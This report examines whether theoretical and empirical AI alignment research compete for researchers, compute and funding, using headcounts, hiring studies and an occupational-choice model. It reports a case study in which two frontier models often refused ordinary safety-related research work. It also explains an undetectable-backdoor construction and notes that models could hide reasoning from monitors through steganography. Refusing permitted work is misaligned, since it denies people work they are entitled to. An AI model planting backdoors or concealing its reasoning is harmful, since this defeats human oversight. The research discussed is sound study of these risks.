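# Competition between theoretical and empirical alignment work for researchers and compute

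## The two kinds of alignment work and what they use

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. It adds that methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones. Some alignment researchers prove theorems or build arguments about what AI systems could do, and others run experiments on existing systems. Both kinds of work need trained people, supervision and money for salaries, and experiments also need processor time, sometimes a great deal. Because the field is small, one kind of work could grow at the other's expense.

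In this report, theoretical work means alignment research whose main product is a proof, a formal model or an argument. Conceptual work is theoretical work done mainly in prose.

A good example of theoretical work is a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently when it meets a particular trigger. They proved that, for one kind of network, someone who can read every number inside the finished model still can't always find a backdoor, given a standard assumption from cryptography. The network passes its input through a layer of cosines with randomly drawn frequencies. An honest builder draws the frequencies from a bell curve, while a dishonest builder draws them from a distribution that resembles the bell curve but has a repeating pattern along one secret direction. To tell the two networks apart, an inspector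 would have to solve a version of "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The dishonest builder can shift an input along the secret direction, which reverses the signs of the cosines and therefore the network's answer. The proof required no large model. It depends on the cosine's periodicity, and UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists a more general method, with less special structure, as an open problem.

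Empirical work means alignment research whose main product is a result from training, testing or examining actual models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models (the most capable of their time) would sabotage an AI company's safety research while working as coding assistants inside the company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety-related work. It is hard to see how anyone could have derived those refusals on paper. The finding is limited to four models in the situations the researchers set up, whereas the backdoor theorem applies to every possible efficient test, though only for one rather unusual kind of network.

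### A spectrum of fields

Most alignment research falls somewhere between these two examples. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that has awarded about £27 million to some 60 projects, and in *Our priority research areas* it orders the fields it wants to support roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, an entry in a funding directory, gives all eleven in order:

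1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory (how much computation a problem requires)
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory (what a system can learn from how much data)
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model)
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
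10. Methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a trained model, and drawing out what it can do)
11. Empirical investigations into AI monitoring and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures)

The ordering applies to fields, and a single problem can span many of them. One example is steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text. If a model can hide its reasoning from the people who monitor its output, monitoring loses much of its value. UK AISI places this problem in the most theoretical field and asks for mathematical bounds on how much a model could conceal in ordinary language. But the same set of questions includes whether a real network could learn the circuits that strong concealment requires, and whether training would reward it for doing so. These are empirical questions, and UK AISI points to work from 2025 in which models developed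 ciphers spontaneously.

Debate, another case, is a proposed way of supervising strong AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* focuses on when supervision schemes like this have good equilibria, meaning that the systems do best for themselves by behaving as the designers hoped. At the research group Arcadia Alignment, Pfau mentors a team running debate experiments whose stated purpose is to carry the theory over to practical alignment tasks.

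UK AISI's list of eleven fields is a poor guide to how much work goes on in each, because UK AISI chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. It also warns readers not to treat longer entries as more important. Five of the eleven fields are plainly mathematical, while theorists make up a far smaller share of the workforce.

### What both kinds of work use

Alignment research of either kind uses researchers' time, money, compute (processor time for training or running models) and supervision. For example, a grant package from the Alignment Project may include cash for salaries and running costs, cloud computing credits, and support from expert researchers, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

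A resource is rival if using it for one purpose leaves less of it for others. A researcher's time is the clearest example, since a year spent on a complexity proof cannot also be spent building evaluations. But empirical work loses something only if that researcher could have built good evaluations. The time of a pure mathematician who has never trained a model, and does not want to, is rival in principle, but empirical work may lose nothing when it goes to theory.

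The two kinds of work can also compete for supervision, because an experienced researcher has limited time to read drafts and talk junior colleagues out of bad ideas. This can happen even when their junior staff have nothing in common, if the same senior person could guide either kind of work.

Money is rival and also the easiest of the four to convert, because it buys the other three. An hour on a given processor is rival between two experiments, but a theorist who works with pen and paper doesn't need that hour. Such a theorist loses out only if whoever paid for the compute could have paid a salary instead. Part of the compute in alignment research comes as earmarked credits from cloud companies, which nobody can turn into wages, so spending those credits on an experiment leaves the theorist no worse off.

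Researchers can share many of their resources without leaving less for anyone else. Any number of people can apply a published theorem, download an open-weight model, or reuse a dataset. Much of the help that theorists and experimenters give each other comes in this form, and sharing it with one more person takes almost no extra work or compute.

### Helping and competing

Whether theory and experiment help each other produce results is a separate question from whether they compete for resources, though people often confuse the two. For example, UK AISI's view that high-assurance alignment will need both formal guarantees and empirical observations is about results. It does not imply that money for experiments is also good for theorists' budgets.

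A toy model makes the difference exact. Let $t$ be the researcher-years that a group spends on theory, $e$ the researcher-years that it spends on experiments, and $R(t, e)$ the value of what comes out. Theory and experiment help each other if an extra year of one makes an extra year of the other more productive, which in symbols is

$$\frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial t \, \partial e} > 0.$$

Theoretical and empirical alignment work compete if a group has a fixed number of years, $N$, to divide between $t$ years of theory and $e$ years of empirical work, so that $t + e = N$. Every year spent on one leaves one less for the other, even if the two depend on each other completely. Suppose the group has ten years and its output is $R = t \times e$, so that each kind of work is worthless without the other. An even split yields 25, a nine-to-one split yields 9, and putting every year into one kind yields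 nothing.

The model also implies that mutual help between theory and experiment makes a bad division of resources more harmful, so it is no reason for a group to stop worrying about the split. If the two did not help each other and their results simply added up, $R = t + e$, every division of the ten years would yield 10.

One Alignment Project grant with this structure funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. With the usual optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Silverstein and Ganguli's alternative is called Energy Conserving Descent. According to UK AISI, its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so mathematicians can partly predict where training will end up. The project will test the method at meaningful scale.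 It will examine whether a change to the attention blocks of a transformer (the design behind current language models) speeds up training, and whether predictability gives real control, for example by steering training away from simpler, misaligned solutions.

The theory supplies the method and a prediction, and the experiments will test whether that prediction holds in a real transformer. The results could well lead Silverstein and Ganguli to revise the theory. The theoretical and empirical work therefore help each other, but they also share one grant and one team's time, so the team produces no new derivations during a month spent getting a training run to work.

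### How many people work on each side

The most detailed headcount comes from Stephen McAleese, who in September 2025 listed every technical AI safety organisation he could find and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs). He estimated about 620 active technical FTEs, and about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. Technical AI safety includes security and the testing of dangerous capabilities as well as alignment.

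McAleese gives each organisation a single label. He labels four active groups "theoretical AI safety research" or "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what it is for a system to have beliefs and goals. They are the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with 4 FTEs, Dovetail Research with 5, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. Together they have 12 FTEs, or 2% of the total. A broader count would add Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2), which he files under interpretability although both start from mathematical theory, along with the interdisciplinary programme PIBBSS (5) and one person working on provably safe AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency. That would bring the theoretical count to 28 FTEs, or between 4% and 5% of the total. His three evaluation groups, METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, have 100. He also lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agent foundations work,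 which had 10 FTEs, as having closed in 2024.

These figures are rough. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and describes the final number for each as an intuitive guess. Apart Research appeared twice in the table, with 10 FTEs and with 40, which he acknowledged as an error. Another version of the count gives 604 active FTEs. His figures for earlier years are less reliable because he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size.

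The main objection to McAleese's count is that it undercounts academics. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley pointed out that many people work on safety at universities without belonging to a self-described safety organisation, and that Chinese groups in particular were missing. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations and used that as a proxy for the field. In an earlier comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had said he suspected academic work was growing faster than the new organisations. Individual entries also look low. The same critic put his own centre at about 18 technical FTEs, where the table has 10, and UK AISI reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited over 100 technical staff, where McAleese has 50.

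It is unclear whether the missing academics and the single labels bias the theoretical share up or down. The missing academics surely include cryptographers, economists and learning theorists who give part of their time to alignment, but also many people who run experiments on language models. Giving each organisation a single label also hides theorists inside large ones. Google DeepMind, for example, does some agent foundations work, but all 30 of its FTEs are counted in a miscellaneous category. Still, only an enormous correction would make theory more than a small share of the field. Even if McAleese found only one theorist in ten and missed no experimenters, theory would have 120 people out of about 730, or a sixth.

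By his figures, the empirical side is so much larger that if six people moved from experiments to theory, it would lose only 1% of its workforce, while the theoretical side would grow by half.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but did not separate theory from experiment. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, tried to list everyone they knew of who works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They named ARC, probably the newly announced group Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. A commenter replied that work on honesty, interpretability and the supervision of current models should also count as direct alignment work, and that the true number of people doing it was therefore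 probably a few hundred.

Those two answers differ almost entirely because they use different definitions, which also affect how large theory's share appears. Under Nguyen and Barnett's narrow definition, few people count, and theorists are a large part of them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses a broader one, and estimates that the company teams that adjust models by optimising their output have more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". If those are added to McAleese's total, ignoring any overlap, his 12 theorists make up about 1% of the combined figure.

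## Mathematical, philosophical and engineering skill, and when two jobs share one talent pool

Competition for people depends on how many researchers can do both theoretical and empirical work, and on which they would choose. Moving six experimenters into theory would enlarge the theoretical side by half only if those six could do theory. The skills involved are mathematical (finding definitions and proving theorems), philosophical (judging whether a concept fits the problem) and engineering (building experiments and getting them to work).

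### The three skills in daily work

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his day as a theorist. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking hard, and tries to formulate and prove theorems. He also looks for papers on the ideas he is developing and checks his thinking with other researchers. He writes that he has never thought that his next step should be an experiment.

Much of this work comes before there is a theorem to prove. About a year after he began independent research in 2022, Altair published a list of his open problems, *My research agenda in agent foundations*. One of them is to define optimisation formally. Informally, a system optimises when it steers its state into a small region of its possible states. Altair also wants a way to measure how much optimisation happens inside a system, and a proof that anything that optimises well across many worlds must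 build a model of which world it is in. He estimated that his own mathematics was at the level of someone about halfway through the first semester of graduate school, so people can start this work with much less training than a professional mathematician has. But he expected to need up to six years to produce a substantial body of results.

Theorists need philosophical skill to judge whether a definition is good. Altair tests his definition of optimisation against examples that include a ball rolling down a hill, biological evolution, human beings and a bottle cap. The cap keeps water inside the bottle, which is a small region of all the places where the water could be. A definition based only on where the water ends up would therefore seem to count the cap as an optimiser. No proof can settle whether this is a fault in the definition or a surprising fact about optimisation, so someone has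 to judge.

Experimenters need the same kind of judgement. For example, UK AISI's researchers had to decide the conceptual question of whether an open refusal to help counts as sabotage before they could report the results of their sabotage tests.

Turning such a question into a working experiment takes engineering skill. An engineer builds the simulated workplace, runs a model through it many times, and records and scores what the model does. When a result looks odd, the engineer has to find out why. A jump in refusals could reflect the model's behaviour, a badly formatted prompt, or a scoring script that counts crashes as refusals. The fault may be anywhere in a large codebase that several other people wrote and keep changing. Proving theorems gives very little practice at this kind of work.

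### Does a theorist need experiments?

Altair describes agent foundations as falling between mathematics and science. Scientists look for theories that explain what people have observed, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not reflect anything real. Altair uses almost purely mathematical methods to try to understand a real phenomenon, agents. Powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to study would be far too dangerous, and in his view current AI models don't display the phenomenon he cares about. He thinks people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and only need to work out what follows from them.

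Altair's favourite comparison is with computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. He argues that once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking their work against any machine. If agents can be studied the same way, engineering skill is of no use in agent foundations research, and a group doing that research loses nothing by hiring people who can't program.

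The most upvoted comment under Altair's post, by an anonymous outsider to AI safety, argues against this at length. The commenter says that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly many similar-looking ones don't, and that researchers can tell them apart only by checking them against observations. The commenter considers famous cases of elegant mathematics that later proved useful misleading, because nobody hears about the rest. Researchers can also already study two imperfect kinds of agent, humans and AI models that anyone can easily question. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter questions why anyone would trust it about more powerful systems. The commenter adds that nobody knows how far real systems behave like agents.

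That last point seems to me the hardest for Altair to answer, because it identifies missing information, and his case rests on the claim that the field doesn't lack information.

Altair replied that he had meant something narrower. He did not run PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, but he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. He would look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims, but after more than three years he did not yet have such a theory. Another commenter, aysja, defended the general approach with examples such as Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines, and pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested and repaired them. Two other readers doubted Altair's history, because Turing seems to have devised his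 machines to settle a question in pure logic, and practical computing came afterwards.

Altair's reply allows for experiments, but only late in the process, when somebody else could run them. The theorist therefore wouldn't need engineering skill, though the research programme as a whole might. Altair also assumes that a theory of agents will resemble computability theory. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, thought it might be more like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to simulate much of the behaviour. If so, theorists would write code from the start.

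Some theorists already work close to real models. Cole Wyeth reported in the same discussion that he had predicted, from theory, that language models would do reasonably well at an idealised prediction task without extra training. The task uses the "universal distribution", which gives more weight to data that short programs can generate. The models apparently did well, though Wyeth called the evidence for the broader idea very loose. A group that wanted more work like Wyeth's would be recruiting from people who could also run experiments, which might not be true of a group that wanted more work like Altair's.

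### A test for a shared pool

Two jobs can ask for similar qualifications without competing for anyone. A better test is to imagine that jobs of one kind become more attractive, through higher pay or better supervision, say, while the other kind stays as it was. If the supply of people for the other kind then falls, the two share a talent pool. In symbols, let $L_E$ be the number of capable people willing to take empirical jobs, and let $a_T$ be the attractiveness of theoretical jobs. The pool is shared if

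$$\frac{\partial L_E}{\partial a_T} < 0.$$

It matters how many researchers theory takes from empirical work, not just whether it takes any. Suppose that better salaries bring in ten new theorists, of whom seven come from university mathematics departments, two from finance and one from an evaluation team. The two fields share a talent pool, but empirical work loses one person while theory gains ten.

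Finance and science are a parallel case, since people have long worried that banks take the best young scientists. Shu, in *Are the "best and brightest" going into finance?*, followed people who earned bachelor's degrees at MIT between 1994 and 2012. Among science and engineering majors, higher grades predicted more patents in the long run but a lower chance of taking a first job in finance. Finance was therefore not systematically attracting the graduates best prepared to innovate. The study examined which graduates chose which jobs and did not directly test whether higher pay in banking reduces the supply of inventors. But it suggests that two employers can recruit from the same graduating class and still want, or get, rather different people.

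### The Roy model of occupational choice

Economists usually analyse choices like these with a model that goes back to a 1951 article by A. D. Roy. *The Roy Model* (Taber, 2015) describes a village with two occupations, hunting and fishing. Each villager knows how many rabbits they would catch by hunting and how many fish by fishing. Their pay is the price of the animal times the number they catch, and they choose the occupation that pays them more.

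For alignment research, let $S_T$ be a person's skill at theory and $S_E$ her skill at experiments, and let $\pi_T$ and $\pi_E$ be the rewards for a unit of each. She chooses theory if $\pi_T S_T > \pi_E S_E$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\ln S_T - \ln S_E > \ln \pi_E - \ln \pi_T.$$

The left side is her comparative advantage in theory, and the right side is the same for everyone. Autor (2026) stresses in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* that her choice depends entirely on comparative advantage, not on absolute skill. If the two rewards are equal, someone with a theory skill of 10 and an experimental skill of 12 does experiments, even if she would be the best theorist in the field because nobody else has a theory skill above 8.

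Heckman (2023), in *Overview*, draws the model as a graph with one skill on each axis. A straight line marks the people who are indifferent between the two jobs and separates those who take one job from those who take the other. When the reward for one skill rises, the line shifts without changing its slope, and only the people between the old line and the new one change jobs.

Pay is not the only reward that matters to alignment researchers, and the model doesn't need it to be. Autor assumes that workers maximise income only for simplicity. Let $b_T$ and $b_E$ stand for everything else that a person values in each job, such as interest and expected impact. Her overall preference for theory is then

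$$D = (\ln \pi_T + \ln S_T + b_T) - (\ln \pi_E + \ln S_E + b_E),$$

and she chooses theory if $D$ is positive. Now let theoretical jobs become more attractive by a small amount $\delta$. The people who leave experiments for theory are those with $D$ between $-\delta$ and zero, in other words those who only just preferred experiments. Someone who could do both jobs well but has a strong preference stays where she is. She is contested only when the two options are close, taking pay, interest and expected impact together.

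Altair's explanation of his own choice fits the model. In his research agenda, he writes that one more person would probably do more good by helping to slow down AI than by working on agent foundations, but not by enough to outweigh his comparative advantage in theory. The alternative he discusses is policy, so empirical alignment work might not gain a researcher if he left theory.

There is good evidence that people sort themselves by comparative advantage. Autor presents a study by Kirkeboen, Leuven and Mogstad of university admissions in Norway, where applicants rank up to 15 combinations of field and institution and a central body offers places in order of school grades. The rankings show each applicant's next-best choice. Because applicants just above a cut-off are much like those just below it, the researchers could estimate what each field was worth to people with the same preferred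 and next-best fields.

Science and engineering are the pair of fields closest to this subject. Applicants who preferred engineering, with science as their next choice, earned about $52,000 more eight years after applying if they completed engineering rather than science. For those with the reverse preference, engineering would have raised earnings by only about $2,000. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about $21,000 and $15,000, but across the fields as a whole, a field also tends to pay more, relative to the alternative, for those who preferred it.

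This kind of sorting makes it hard to measure a talent pool by looking at who holds which job. Nobody observes how well today's theorists would have done as experimenters, because they never tried. Taber shows that to recover these hidden skills, economists need something that changes the reward for one occupation but not the other. A new grant for complexity theory would qualify, but a general rise in enthusiasm for AI safety would not, because it makes both kinds of job more attractive.

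### How many people could do both

Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 are good enough at theory to be hired for it and 100 are good enough at experiments. If the two skills are independent, a tenth of the capable theorists are also capable experimenters, so 10 people qualify for both jobs and 190 qualify for at least one. If the skills are identical, the same 100 people qualify for both.

Between these extremes, the overlap depends on the correlation between the two skills, which is 0 when they have no linear relationship and 1 when the relationship is perfectly linear and positive. If the correlation is 0.5 and the skills follow a two-dimensional bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution), about 32 of the 168 people who clear at least one bar clear both. So even with a fairly strong correlation, four in five of the employable people can do only one of the jobs.

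The overlap limits how much the two jobs can compete for people, and the Roy model gives the number who would move. In this calculation, there are no hiring bars, and all 1,000 people choose between the two jobs according to their skills. The last two columns of the table show how many leave experiments for theory when theory becomes more attractive by a tenth of a standard deviation of (log) skill. In the first of these columns, the two jobs start out equally attractive to the average person, and in the second, experiments start out two standard deviations ahead.

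| Correlation | Clear both bars | Clear either bar | Move, jobs equally attractive | Move, experiments far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 190 | 28 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 168 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 131 | 88 | 0 |

When theoretical and empirical work are about equally attractive, a higher correlation between the skills they need means that more people switch when one job improves slightly, because more people are about equally good at both. When empirical work is much more attractive, a higher correlation means that fewer people switch. Only people with an unusually large advantage in theory are then close to indifferent between the jobs, and there are few of them if the skills go together. Two jobs can therefore need almost the same skills and still compete for hardly anyone, if one is much better for nearly everybody.

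These numbers depend on the bell curve, which Roy's original model also assumed for the logarithms of skills. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the model's major implications still hold if differences in skill are merely log-concave, a condition that many single-peaked distributions satisfy. Distributions with very heavy tails don't satisfy it, which could matter here if a handful of people are enormously better at theory than at anything else.

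### How closely the skills go together

I know of no study that has measured theorem-proving, conceptual judgement and research engineering in the same people. The closest evidence concerns beginners. For *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues taught Python to 36 adults who had never programmed, in ten 45-minute sessions. The learners then had to write a rock-paper-scissors game, and three raters marked the code.

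The marks had a correlation of 0.71 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and of 0.54 with both numeracy and aptitude for learning foreign languages. But when the researchers used all the measures together to predict the marks, numeracy did not improve the prediction. Fluid reasoning explained about half of the variation, and language aptitude and working memory explained smaller shares. People who were good with numbers apparently learned to program well largely because they were good at reasoning in general.

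The correlation with numeracy is close to the 0.5 in the worked example, but this is partly luck. Only 31 people took the numeracy test, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. Basic numeracy is also much simpler than number theory, and a rock-paper-scissors game is much simpler than a large research codebase.

Two other studies found weaker links. In *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning*, programmers did better than non-programmers on the harder figural puzzles, but no better on numerical or verbal ones. *Exploring Latent Profiles of Metacognition and Their Impact on Computational Thinking* reports correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 for mathematical modelling and a disposition towards computational thinking among high-school students. I suspect the skills are moderately correlated in the general population, mostly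 through general reasoning ability, but the correlation among researchers is unknown.

People who work in alignment may well have the impression that those who are better at mathematics tend to be worse at programming, because they mostly meet people who have already passed a selection. Suppose a training programme adds up each applicant's scores in mathematics and programming and admits the top tenth. An applicant with mediocre mathematics gets in only if her programming is outstanding, and vice versa. Among those admitted, people who are stronger in one subject therefore tend to be weaker in the other. If the correlation among all applicants is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among those admitted is about −0.33.

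The same thing happens among the 168 employable people in the worked example. Anyone in that group who fails the theory bar must have cleared the experimental one to be included. Within the group, clearing one bar therefore has a correlation of about −0.7 with clearing the other, even though the underlying skills are positively related and 32 people can do both jobs. A supervisor who noticed that the best mathematicians in a programme were poor programmers couldn't conclude that the two skills rarely go together among its applicants.

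### Three candidates

A number theorist who cannot code is not in the same talent pool as experimenters. If theoretical alignment jobs become more attractive, he may leave his university for one, but the supply of experimenters stays the same. If experimental jobs become more attractive, he still can't do them, so he stays in theory unless the gap grows large enough to make him retrain.

A machine-learning engineer with no taste for proof is in a similar position on the empirical side. If she didn't run alignment experiments, she would probably work on a product team at a technology company. A charity that attracts her by raising salaries for evaluation engineers takes her from that team, so theoretical work doesn't lose a researcher. This holds even if she got excellent marks in mathematics at university, because her $b_T$ is so low that no realistic theory salary would make up for it.

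Theoretical and empirical alignment work could compete for a physicist with training in both. Suppose that, counting pay, interest and expected impact, a theory post is worth $150,000 a year to her and an experimental post $160,000, so she runs experiments. If a funder then raises theory salaries by $15,000, she moves, and the empirical side loses a good researcher. She might also move with no change in pay if she came to believe that theory was more likely to produce something useful in time. But if the experimental post had been worth $250,000 to her, the same raise would not have moved her, even though her skills would be the same. And if her best alternative to theory were a job in a physics department, a better theory post might draw her from there without taking a researcher away from experiments.

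Most groups of such physicists would include all of these cases. Suppose ten of them could do either job but all do experiments, and the extra pay it would take to move each to theory is spread evenly between nothing and $100,000 a year. The $15,000 raise would then move one or two of them.

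## What recruitment and hiring show about overlap

Hiring decisions and admissions records give some idea of how many people, like those physicists, could do either job and might move for a slightly better offer. Much of the evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London that places new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. MATS has twice asked employers whom they want to hire, and its admissions figures show how many applicants were open to both theoretical and empirical projects.

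### Whom employers want

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts about the researchers that AI safety organisations needed. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The team sorted researchers into three archetypes.

Connectors, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and use their own models of the problem to choose what to work on. Iterators, such as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, are strong experimenters who run many experiments quickly and use each result to guide the next one. Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but are best at managing people and projects or at communication.

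Demand for the three depended on the type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Stated preference in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators over Amplifiers |
| Technical safety groups with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators over machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety groups with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers over Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators over Connectors |

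The company teams had a long backlog of experiments, and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small groups had formed around one Connector's idea and had no use for a second Connector. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the other two groups did. In a discussion of the results, a co-author of the study wrote that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. But a commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team replied that the team's most important vacancy was for managers.

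Few organisations wanted more Connectors, yet many aspiring ones were applying to MATS and similar programmes. One interviewee complained that the field had plenty of "idea guys" with poor ideas. Most organisations would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, later told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the people who run research groups say they already have more ideas than they can carry out.

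This doesn't show that employers were turning away theorists, because Connectors are not pure theorists, and most can design and run experiments. The study also concentrated on research into AI systems built much like today's, and took the view that there were few openings for any other kind of theoretical work. Someone like Altair, who proves theorems about agents and runs no experiments, doesn't really fit any of the three archetypes.

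Still, a surplus of aspiring Connectors affects how many researchers theoretical work takes from empirical teams. If a funder creates ten theoretical posts and fills them with people whom no experimental team was going to hire, experimental teams lose nobody that year. They lose people later only if some of the ten would otherwise have retrained as Iterators. According to yams and colleagues, that retraining can take six months or more even for technically strong people from outside AI safety.

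A commenter named Jamie pointed out a weakness in the study's design. Asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Founders are often Connectors, so a survey of organisations that already have one misses the demand for Connectors in new organisations. The authors replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

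### The forecast for Connectors

MATS repeated the exercise in the fourth quarter of 2025, conducting 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI systems would be doing more of the daily experimental work.

The 2024 study described Connectors as people who link theory and experiment, but the 2025 study describes them as people who create entirely new research paradigms, so their results are not quite about the same group. When asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked, but that the AI companies now wanted something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with excellent judgement about what to study.

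If the forecast is right, theoretical and empirical teams will compete for people more than they do now. Employers would care less about how fast someone runs experiments and more about whether they can pick a good problem and judge whether a concept fits it, which theorists also need to do. A mathematician who only wants to prove theorems would still be outside the shared pool, but experimental teams would start to want some of the conceptual researchers they turned down in 2024.

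Both studies rest on interviewees' impressions. MATS chose the organisations, and it describes the 2025 results as a synthesis of interviews and doesn't claim they are quantitative. The 2024 interviews were anonymous and reported only as a collective view, so readers can't tell how many people held each opinion. The forecast is weaker evidence than the statements about current vacancies, because hiring managers know whom they are trying to recruit today but can only guess about 2027. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs disagreed.

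### What the training programmes select for

Admissions criteria show more directly which skills newcomers need for each kind of work. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, started two programmes in 2026: the Intensive, a taught course of about four weeks, and the Fellowship, roughly three months of mentored research. Iliad says it will select applicants on "estimated mathematical strength" (*Announcing*, 2026). It mainly looks for degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and also considers research experience and motivation. It promises that the Intensive will have more mathematics and less coding than ARENA, a course in the engineering side of alignment research.

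The mathematical bar for the Intensive has not been especially high. One prospective applicant had taken university calculus and probability and had self-studied linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad replied that this would probably have been enough for the April 2026 course, which took 16 of 40 applicants, but that the bar might rise.

MATS asks applicants to choose between tracks. For the Theory track, it wants "deep mathematical maturity", and the projects cover agent foundations, formal models of trust, the theory of interpretability, and AI welfare. For the Empirical track, which is the largest, MATS has described ideal candidates as people whose main tool is machine-learning engineering, usually with strong Python. It gives formal education and seniority less weight there than in other tracks.

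An experimental programme can give mathematics little weight when it scores applicants. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the score for applicants to the Empirical track in summer 2026 was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical part, or 7% of the total score, and machine-learning and software engineering made up the other 28%.

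These figures need some caution because they come from an unsigned analysis, and some of the written commentary contradicts the tables. The analysis reads like an internal evaluation but is on a website outside MATS's own domain. Its overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026.

The 7% is also an average over very different kinds of empirical work. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each skill affected an applicant's chance of being ranked by a mentor, holding other skills constant. For interpretability mentors, mathematics had the largest effect of any skill, with a score one standard deviation higher multiplying the odds by about 3.2. The multiplier was about 1.2 for mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems and 0.9 for those testing dangerous capabilities, so mathematics made little difference to either group. The interpretability estimate is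 imprecise because those mentors ranked only 41 people in a single cohort. But if it is roughly right, someone strong enough in mathematics to interest Iliad would also interest an interpretability team, but would have no particular advantage with an evaluation team.

MATS also recruits for empirical work where theorists are likely to be. It advertised Nanda's interpretability projects on DMANET, a mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms (MATS, 2025), and used the same list for its autumn fellowship (MATS, 2026). In its general guidance, MATS says that many successful fellows come from mathematics or physics, and that machine learning experience helps but isn't necessary. A theoretical computer scientist thinking about alignment may therefore hear from both theoretical and empirical programmes, though the advertisements don't prove that anyone on the list applied.

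Applicants' backgrounds also overlap. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 28% of applicants to the last cohort before summer 2026 had doctoral-level education and another 36% had a master's degree. Many could plausibly have studied the subjects Iliad looks for, although the page doesn't break the figures down by subject.

Iliad teaches its students practical skills as well as theory. The April course included an introduction to machine-learning engineering and a day on interpretability. On the reinforcement learning day, students could choose between a sheet of theoretical problems and ARENA's practical introduction. Some of the mathematicians Iliad brings into the field could therefore end up running experiments.

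### How many people apply for both

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that applicants may choose as many tracks as they like. The published totals don't say how many chose both Theory and Empirical, but they do imply a minimum. Of the 1,991 people who passed the first screening for summer 2026, 1,592 had chosen Empirical and 600 had chosen Theory. Those two numbers add up to 2,192, so at least 201 people must have chosen both. The same subtraction works at each later stage:

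| Stage, summer 2026 | All applicants | Chose Empirical | Chose Theory | Chose both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 1,592 | 600 | 201 |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 638 | 229 | 63 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 147 | 75 | 33 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 | 17 |

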